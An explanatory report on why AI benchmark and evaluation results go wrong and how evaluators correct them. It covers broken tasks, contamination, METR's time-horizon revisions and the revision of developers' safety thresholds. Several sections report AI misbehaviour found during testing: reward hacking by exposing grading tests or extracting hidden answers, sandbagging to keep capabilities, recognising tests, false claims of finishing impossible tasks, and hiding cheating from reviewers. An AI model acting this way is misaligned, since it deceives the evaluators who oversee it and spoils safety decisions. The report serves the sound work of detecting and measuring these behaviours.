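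FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished maths problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, has had the same problem. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were correct but waited for people to check them before publishing new scores. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update on 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

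Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, as expected if wrong reference answers had been lowering every model's score. The errors probably made little difference to anyone using the old version to decide which of two models was better at mathematics, but anyone who had set a threshold at a particular score would have thought the models were further from it than they were.

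Epoch and OpenAI both used AI models to find errors that human checkers had missed. OpenAI says that checks on this scale would have been impractical until recently. As models improve, existing tests become less useful but also easier to check, so there is less excuse for waiting until a test's scores look strange before checking it.

### Contamination

Contamination raises a score. The model has seen the tasks or their answers in training, or it can look them up during the test.

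OpenAI first suspected that SWE-bench Verified was misleading because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered roughly which version of Django, the software used in the task, had introduced that parameter.

OpenAI then looked for contamination systematically. For each problem, it gave GPT-5 the solution and 15 turns to get another model to reveal what it had memorized. A third model rated how much each reply disclosed. When a reply disclosed a lot, another check made sure GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one of Anthropic's and one of Google's, and reports that all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. For one task,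 Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identification number.

A probe like this can show that a model has seen a task, but not that it hasn't, since a model may benefit from something it can't recite. It also doesn't measure how much the memory raised the model's score.

Contamination raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, but the two errors don't cancel out. A model that remembers the original repair also remembers the arbitrary function name that the tests require, so it passes where an equally good programmer who hadn't seen the repair would fail. The broken tasks therefore reward exposure to the answers, which is why OpenAI stopped using the benchmark instead of adjusting its scores.

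Looking up an answer during the test is easier to catch than recalling one from training, because the model has to do something to find it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. Evaluators can delete the histories and rerun the test. Since they can't remove what a model learned in training, their best protection against memorized answers is to use new or private tasks.

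A private test may still be accessible to one of the developers being compared. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but anyone comparing its models with a competitor's should look separately at the scores on problems OpenAI hasn't seen.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking also raises a score, and evaluators usually detect it by checking successful runs. METR runs a new model six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in total. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, language models, keyword searches and METR staff flag suspicious runs, then several people check these and decide how to re-score them. This kind of check roughly halved METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon.

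When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The effect on the result was large because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which can be written as

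*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person *t* hours, and *k* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, because when *t* equals *h* the chance is exactly one half. To locate *h* for a strong model, METR needs results from long tasks, and METR (2026) had only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more. A different ruling on a few of those can move the estimate a long way. METR calculated it under three rules:

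| How METR scored the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these estimates robust.

No rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats can be correct, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a 20-hour task. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator leaves those runs out. The evaluator wants to know how often the model would have succeeded if there had been no shortcut. The four cheating runs don't show whether it would have, so the answer could be anything from 30% to 70%.

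Each rule assumes something about how the model would have done without cheating. Scoring the cheats as failures assumes that it could not have done the work, though it may have cheated only because that was quicker. Scoring them as successes assumes that it could have done the work every time. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well in those four attempts as in the other six, which is too generous if models cheat mostly when they are stuck. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving them out also removed all the data from several of the most informative long tasks.

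Evaluators can get the missing information only by closing the loophole and running the task again. They may have to do this several times, because the model may find another loophole. Rewriting the instructions may also help, since METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat.

In the meantime, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The judgement may well be right, but it is less independent than METR's own measurement would have been.

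AISI found that every model it checked for cheating in its cyber tests had tried to cheat. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), with GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and AISI saw no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol stood out for cheating in METR's tests but not in AISI's, perhaps because the tasks, harnesses and definitions of cheating differed. A cheating rate measured on one set of tasks is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

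### Refusals

Refusals lower a capability score because a pass rate counts them as failures. Evaluators have to look at the answers to tell whether a model refused or couldn't answer. In one early case study, AISI analysed 6,390 records of agents at work and found both refusals and faults in how the agents used tools.

The effect can reverse a comparison. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models' knowledge of biology, tested several models on human pathology and molecular biology. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. On the questions they answered, they scored higher than the unreleased model that SecureBio was assessing, which beat all the others.

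Counting only answered questions is a useful correction, but it has the same weakness as leaving out runs in which a model cheated. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 32 of the other 40 right. Its raw score is 32% and its corrected score is 80%. If it had answered everything, it could have scored anywhere from 32% to 92%. The 80% is a good estimate only if the refused questions were about as hard as the rest, which is doubtful if the model refuses the most specialised and dangerous ones.

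It's better to use one of the reduced-safeguard versions that developers often give government testers. OpenAI reports that CAISI's cyber experts mainly used the launch version of GPT-5.5 when they examined the model, and switched to a version with fewer refusals when it refused a request. An evaluator without such a version can still report how many questions the model refused and treat the raw score as a lower bound.

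### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Sandbagging lowers a capability score too, but it is harder to spot than a refusal because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. Evaluators look for it by asking the model the same questions with and without information that a high score would have consequences it might try to avoid, such as the removal of a skill. If the model does worse with that information, it is probably sandbagging.

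Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported that GPT-5 sandbagged to keep its capabilities. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model Apollo had evaluated that didn't sandbag on any of these tasks. It scored 99.6% on one task despite an incentive to stay below 50%, but it showed clear signs of recognising the test in 52% of the samples with that incentive. In some, it described the test in its reasoning as a "sandbagging/deception eval".

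The result supports the narrow claim that GPT-5.5 did not underperform on these questions when it had this incentive. It may support slightly more, because the model also did well in the 48% of samples without clear signs that it recognised the test. Even if every wrong answer came from those samples, it still got more than 99% of them right.

However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so nobody knows how many of the 48% were unaware. The result also doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would behave in a more convincing situation, or on questions where it had reason to think nobody could tell a deliberate mistake from a real one. The 52% doesn't show that GPT-5.5 answered correctly *because* it recognised the test. The incentive probably gave the test away, since GPT-5.5 showed no signs of recognising the test when given the same task without the incentive. To learn whether recognition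 changes behaviour, evaluators would have to vary how recognisable the test is while keeping the incentive the same.

Evaluation awareness can make a model look less dangerous by lowering some scores and raising others. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that when a model recognises a test, it may do worse if the test measures dangerous skills, or may present itself as safer and more cooperative than it is.

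Removing the clues is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Evaluators can't just count how often a model mentions being tested. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's tests, the share of samples with clear signs of awareness rose from 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex to 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 22.1% for GPT-5.5. The rate was lower for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Forkast quotes Apollo as warning that this was "not an unambiguous improvement". The model might have been less aware of the tests, or its awareness might have become harder to see.

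METR reasons similarly about misbehaviour in general. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI noticed, because OpenAI would probably also notice worse misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model's reasoning to look good, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions.

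If reviewers can't rule out sandbagging, they can leave a margin for error. Apollo Research (2026) points out that the EU's Code of Practice for makers of general-purpose models calls for such margins and for elicitation methods that minimise sandbagging. For example, a developer might treat a model as having reached a threshold while its score is still some way below it. This works well for ordinary measurement error but is less convincing for sandbagging, because a model that can hide some of its ability might be able to hide nearly all of it, and nobody knows how wide the margin would have to be.

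### Reading the record of each run

Most of these faults don't show up in a pass rate, so evaluators now also read the record of what an agent did, known as a transcript or log. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* says that a transcript typically includes the instructions, the agent's comments and every tool call. A transcript can be dozens of pages long.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that no evaluation of an agent is credible without log analysis. Their reasons include that shortcuts and faulty tasks can move a score in either direction, and that a good score can hide dangerous actions. In AISI's own cyber tests in 2026, for example, agents acted against real people and organisations, which a success rate would not have revealed. Several of the paper's co-authors work for AISI and Apollo,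 which already analyse logs.

Reviewers need to check a model's account of what it did against the commands it ran and the files it opened, because the account alone is not reliable. AISI found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning either. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 claimed in 29% of samples to have finished an impossible programming task.

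Tests produce far more material than people can read. If each of METR's roughly 1,000 runs produced 30 pages, its staff would have 30,000 pages to read for one model. CAISI judged it infeasible to review every transcript by hand and built a system in which language models search them for cheating. In a joint paper, CAISI, AISI and other evaluators describe how to build such a scanner. According to NIST, the process involves repeatedly testing and improving it. The people checking a scanner need to read some of the transcripts it did not flag, because reading only the flagged ones would reveal its false alarms but not the cheating it missed.

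In October 2026 AISI introduced Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, decide what to investigate closely, and check their interpretation against the transcript. The check matters because someone working from a summary of thousands of steps can easily accept a plausible explanation that the steps don't support.

### Who decides which results to discard?

One objection is that evaluators who can throw out results they consider invalid can choose the answer. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours using the same runs, so someone who wanted the model to look weak or strong could have found a plausible rule to support either conclusion.

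The objection applies to honest evaluators too, because they tend to look hardest at the results that surprise them. Every correction lowers the score if they check only successes for cheating, and almost every correction raises it if they check only failures for broken tasks, as OpenAI in effect did with SWE-bench Verified. METR looks for errors in both directions, since it also checks whether a model had enough tokens to finish its work.

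Before the first run, evaluators should write down what will count as cheating, a refusal or a broken task, how each will affect the score, and who will judge doubtful cases. They should apply the same rules to every model, and to successes as well as failures. Where possible, the people judging a run shouldn't know which model produced it or how their decision would affect the result.

They should also publish the result with and without the disputed runs. METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can see how little they can conclude from the runs. OpenAI asks evaluators to say which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on those decisions.

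Rules written before a test can't cover every exploit a model might find, and it would be silly to accept a plainly false success just because nobody had thought to forbid it. Evaluators can exclude such a run as long as they say that they made the decision afterwards and show what the score would have been if they had counted the run.

A developer also needs a rule for what to do when the published results disagree. Suppose a safety framework set a threshold at a time horizon of 50 hours. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol and its entire confidence interval would fall below the threshold, but the other two estimates would be above it. A developer keen to release the model would cite the standard estimate, and a critic would cite the others. The framework should set the rule in advance too, for instance by treating the threshold as reached until someone has repaired the test and rerun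 it. The developer would then have a strong reason to help pay for the repair.

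## How can results be compared after a test has changed?

After evaluators repair a test or replace it with a harder one, they can't directly compare the new scores with the old ones. Suppose last year's model scored 40% and this year's scores 70%, but the evaluators rewrote a third of the tasks in between. The model may have improved, the test may have become easier, or both.

Evaluators can compare results from two versions of a test by running some of the same models on both. Suppose last year's model scored 40% on the old version and this year's model scored 70% on the new one. If last year's model scores 65% on the new version, the new test accounts for 25 of the 30 points and the new model for only 5. The evaluators should also run this year's model on the old version. If it scores 45% there, its lead over last year's model is 5 points on both versions. If it scores 60%, its lead is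 20 points on the old version and 5 on the new one. In that case, the versions probably measure somewhat different abilities, and no fixed correction will convert one score into the other. Either way, the evaluators should label the versions and publish both sets of results, so that nobody mixes them by accident.

METR's time horizon is a good case to study because METR has revised it several times and published figures from before and after.

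### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The curve that METR fits to a model's successes and failures is a logistic function, which is S-shaped, of the logarithm of task length. In terms of odds, it is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *s* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

As before, *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which *p* is one half. The slope *s* is how much the log odds of success fall each time *t* doubles.

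Two points on the curve determine its slope, *s*. METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, so *s* is 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the model's odds of success by about a third. The curve predicts a 71% success rate on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks.

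This slope is shallow, so small differences in performance change the horizon a lot. If the model succeeded on 55% of the 289-minute tasks instead of 50%, and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would rise by 41%, to nearly seven hours.

### New tasks and new software

In January 2026, METR released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, bringing the total from 170 to 228. It also replaced Vivaria, METR's own software for running tests, with AISI's Inspect. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, although the model was the same. Given the slope above, that rise corresponds to only about 1.5 percentage points of success on a five-hour task.

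METR could examine the two changes separately because it ran three models in all four combinations of tasks and software. The table gives their time horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Moving to Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. Neither change made much difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of this variation is due to chance, so METR also compared the two programs task by task on the old suite. It found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, which suggests that some models are more sensitive than others to the software used to run them.

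Claude Opus 4.5's result fell from 289 minutes to 270 when METR changed only the software, and rose to 320 with the new tasks. The overall 11% rise therefore combined a decrease from the software change with a larger increase from the new tasks.

The estimates for other models changed more. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, progress since 2023 looked faster, and the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Over two years, horizons would grow about 48-fold at the new rate, compared with about 21-fold at the old one. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and the suite is better overall.

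METR had published horizons for 33 models under the old version but re-estimated only 14. Some models were no longer publicly available, and the oldest would have needed large changes to the harness. To extend the new trend back to 2019, METR combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new estimates for later models. The combined trend had the same doubling time as the original, 196 days. This match is weaker evidence that the two versions agree than it seems, because both trends use the same three early estimates, which strongly affect the slope.

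### A correction to the calculation

In March 2026, METR corrected its method of fitting the curves. The calculation had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow (METR, 2026). A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only towards the longest ones. A shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so METR had overestimated these models' horizons. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

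METR had kept the results of the attempts, so it could recalculate from them without running any model again. The January revision had taken much more work because it included new tasks, for which METR had no earlier results.

Readers can still be misled if they compare figures from before and after the correction. METR's January figure for Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes, is uncorrected. Claude Opus 4.6's corrected horizon of about 12 hours is 2.2 times as long, but if the correction lowered the older model's figure by 10%, for example, the ratio would be 2.5. METR's results page dates the correction 3 March, but the version is still called Time Horizon 1.1, so readers have to check when each figure came out to know which set it belongs to.

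METR also tried other reasonable ways of doing the calculation. In one, it changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This was strictly better than the model's real performance, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the curve was steeper and dropped to 50% at a shorter task length. When METR used the real results but left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of those tasks. As with the scoring of cheating runs, METR can publish the result under each choice to show readers how much the estimate depends on it.

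### Longer tasks and less tidy ones

By May 2026, the best models were near the limit of what the suite could measure, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that needed judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

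Adding tasks like these changes what a suite measures as well as its range. If evaluators added judgement tasks to a coding suite and calculated a single horizon from all the tasks, a model could appear to get worse even though it hadn't changed. They can avoid this by reporting the two kinds of task separately and keeping the old coding tasks so that new results can be compared with earlier ones.

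Even on a fixed suite, the same proportional increase in time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time task length doubles. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for models, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. A model whose horizon went from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

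The human times are uncertain too. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, tested how this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the human times are wrong, the growth rate therefore seems more reliable than any single horizon. It is more sensitive to a change of tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 by a fifth. A developer that sets a threshold at a fixed number of hours is exposed both to errors in the human times and to changes in the tasks.

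### When only the harness changes

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts models into unfamiliar puzzle environments to measure how efficiently they learn. GPT-6 Astra received two ARC-AGI-3 scores on the same day in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the lower score came from the benchmark's neutral Standard harness and the higher one from a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers could not use. Because the model was the same, the 37-point gap is due to the harness.

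The higher score suits claims about capability, and the lower one suits comparisons between models. Switching between them is a mistake. If OpenAI's next model scored 80% on the Standard harness, readers who remembered the headline figure of 99.9% would see a decline, even though the score would be a gain of about 17 points on that harness.

The Foundation had already revised the benchmark's launch results once. The first version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*, in March 2026, gave the best score of any frontier model as 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April revision, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The revision changed which company was ahead, but at either score models could solve almost none of the puzzles. FrontierMath's correction, by contrast, raised scores but left the ranking broadly similar. To judge whether an old result is still usable, a reviewer has to know whether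 the decision it informs depends on the ranking, the score or the rate of change.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Few models have taken every test, because developers retire old models before the hardest tests appear and evaluators seldom run new models on easy ones. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index uses models that have taken several tests to link the other models' results. It assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. The expected score is a logistic function of the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty. The curve resembles METR's, but Epoch infers difficulty from models' scores rather than from how long people take.

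To see how linking works, suppose model A scores 50% on an old test and model B scores 80%. On a new, harder test, B scores 20% and model C scores 50%. A and C have not taken the same test, but both can be compared with B. On the old test, B's odds of success are 4 to 1 and A's are 1 to 1, so B's odds are four times A's. On the new test, C's odds are four times B's. If the two tests have the same slope, C's odds should be 16 times A's on either test, so C would score about 94% on the old one.

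The calculation depends heavily on B. Suppose B scored 20% on the new test only because it had seen some of the answers in training, and would otherwise have scored 10%. With the 10% score, C's odds would be nine times B's and 36 times A's. The ten-point error would therefore have cut the estimated ratio of C's odds to A's by more than half. Using many models that took both tests makes each one less important, but it doesn't help if all of them saw the answers.

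The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability on every test. This works fairly well when models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at programming. But if a developer improved only its model's hacking, an index built from many subjects would barely rise. A reviewer can use the index to follow general progress, but not to decide whether a model has reached a threshold for cyber or biological risk.

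METR used an index of this kind when it investigated Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Comparing growth rates this way requires assuming that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. Fithian found this kind of assumption to be false for part of METR's scale.

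### How much a few attempts can show

All these methods start from success rates, and in expensive tests the rates often come from ten or twelve attempts. A Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. For *n* attempts with an observed success rate *q*, its ends are

(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

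where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Applied to AISI's cyber-range results, it gives:

| Model and range | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Later checkpoint, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

AISI gave both checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview the same test, so their results can be compared fairly. A similar calculation for the difference between them gives an interval from 12 percentage points in favour of the earlier checkpoint to 60 in favour of the later one. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

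GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record supports the claim that it solves Zero Energy at least three times in four under the same conditions, but showing 90% reliability would take 35 successes in a row. At the median cost of $168 per solution, the 23 additional runs needed would cost about $3,900, so a reviewer who needed that assurance could probably afford them.

The two models attacked different networks, so the table doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is a better hacker than Claude Mythos Preview. More attempts would narrow the intervals but wouldn't make the comparison valid. A valid comparison requires running at least one of the models on the other's test.

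A Wilson interval also covers only the random variation between repeated attempts at one task. METR's intervals cover the choice of tasks too, because METR repeatedly draws random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts and recalculates the horizon each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval was 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old suite and 170 to 729 minutes on the new one. These intervals are too wide for comparing two models tested on the same tasks, since an easy selection of tasks would have helped both. Evaluators can remove this shared effect by comparing the models task by task, as METR did when it compared Vivaria and Inspect.

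### What to record

A later reviewer can make these comparisons only if the original evaluator kept the right records. *Best Practice* (July 2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out what to keep. It builds on AI 800-2, a NIST draft, and mainly covers automated question-and-answer tests, though the Network says much of it also applies to agents.

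The Network recommends giving each version of a test a three-part number, such as 1.0.0. The first number changes when evaluators redesign the test, the second when they add or adjust something, and the third when they fix a bug. Under this scheme, METR could have used the label 1.1.1 for its figures after the March correction, and readers would not have had to look up their dates.

Evaluators should also keep the full logs, including those of any language model that did the marking, and note whether each run was for debugging, tuning or the final result. With the logs they should record:

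- the exact version of the model and the company that served it, since different providers may run the same model with materially different abilities;
- the commit hash, a code that identifies the precise state of the test software;
- the prompts, the scoring rules and settings such as reasoning effort;
- whether the safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them;
- the number of attempts, how the evaluators combined them into a score, and the uncertainty of the result.

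The Network distinguishes between how a model produces its answers and how evaluators mark them. Evaluators may adapt prompts to each model if they want its best performance, but they should always mark the answers the same way. If they adapt the prompts, they should record what they tried and discarded, and tune them on different tasks from those they use for the final score. Otherwise a later reviewer can't tell how much of a model's lead came from extra effort on its prompts.

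Published results fall far short of this. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that combines scattered reports into one record for each result and flags missing information. They applied it to more than 100,000 results from 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same kind of result, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of these details and the developers none. The system can read only public information, so developers may have kept better records than these figures suggest, but outsiders can't use them unless they are published.

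Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time. Without the settings, a reader can't tell whether such a difference comes from the harness, the scoring or an error.

Good records are not enough if the model or the test is no longer available. METR ran two older OpenAI models on its new tasks just before OpenAI withdrew the models. If it had waited, it would have had two fewer models with scores on both versions of the test. AISI will face the same problem when it repairs the Zero Energy range. To compare a future model with GPT-6.2 Astra, it will have to either run GPT-6.2 Astra on the repaired range or keep a copy of the current range, with its misconfigured router, and run the future model on that.

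## When should the criteria for a decision be revised?

Rerunning models can help justify a new test but not a new capability threshold, because a threshold also depends on how much risk someone is willing to accept. A developer that changes a threshold has to give a reason, and some reasons are much stronger than others.

Consider again the invented developer whose framework treats five successes in ten attempts on a cyber range as the ability to take over a company's network. Suppose it wants to raise the threshold to eight. It might give any of four reasons:

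- **The old measure was wrong.** The range turned out to be much easier than real networks, so a model can succeed five times there and still fail against a real company.
- **Understanding of the danger improved.** Investigators studied past attacks and found that criminals rarely got stuck at this stage, so a model that helps with it adds less harm than the developer had assumed.
- **The surrounding world changed.** Most companies have installed better defences since the developer set the threshold.
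- **Compliance became costly, or competitors moved ahead.** A rival sells a model that succeeds nine times, and customers are leaving.

A useful test is whether eight would have been the better threshold on the day the developer chose five. If the range was too easy or the developer had misunderstood how attacks work, five was a mistake from the start, and eight serves the original purpose better. If companies have since improved their defences or a rival has moved ahead, five was still reasonable when the developer set it, and nothing the developer has learned about the model or the attack shows otherwise.

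The developer may still be right to change the threshold, but it has to justify the change separately. If it cites better defences, it has to show that companies, including small ones, actually have them and that they work against this model. If it cites the rival, it has to show, with evidence other than lost sales, that its own release would add little harm or that falling behind would make the world more dangerous.

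Revisions often mix these reasons. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes three examples from October 2024. Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had described was dangerous enough. It dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because evaluators could not say how wide the buffer should be. It also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The longer interval may have improved the tests, but it also made compliance easier. All three changes loosened Anthropic's requirements, so readers cannot tell why a criterion was revised just from whether it became looser or stricter.

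### Fixed or revisable?

The argument for fixed criteria is that a criterion matters only when the developer wants to do something it forbids. If the developer can rewrite the criterion at that moment, it does not restrain the developer. Other people also rely on the criteria. Employees may join a company because of its promises, and legislators may delay passing a law for the same reason.

The argument for revisable criteria is that developers wrote the early ones with little evidence, for models that did not yet exist. Some were bound to be too strict, too lax or impossible to test. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write a good criterion. In February 2026 the company set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities,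 not researchers' productivity. In July it revised the threshold again to settle whether steady progress that would have been far slower without AI would count, and decided that it would not.

The threshold would be hard to apply even if its wording were settled. METR used a different baseline to estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up, and its estimate was too uncertain to show whether the pace had doubled.

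Fixed criteria can also distort the measurements. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 rewrite, describes enormous pressure inside the company to find that models lacked the relevant abilities (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

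Karnofsky treats this as a reason to make the consequences less rigid, but it is at least as good a reason to have someone other than the developer judge the model. A developer that can't change a threshold can still decide whether its model has crossed it, so a fixed threshold restrains the developer only if an outsider has a say in that decision.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

The hardest case for both arguments is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

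The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied stricter levels to more dangerous abilities. Anthropic would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The May 2025 version (Anthropic, 2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

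The pledge always allowed exceptions, which Anthropic later broadened. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, that the 2023 version allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

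In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It made security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model a recommendation for the industry, and dropped its general pledge to pause.

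Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must delay until it matches them. Neither commitment applies if some competitors are close behind and careless.

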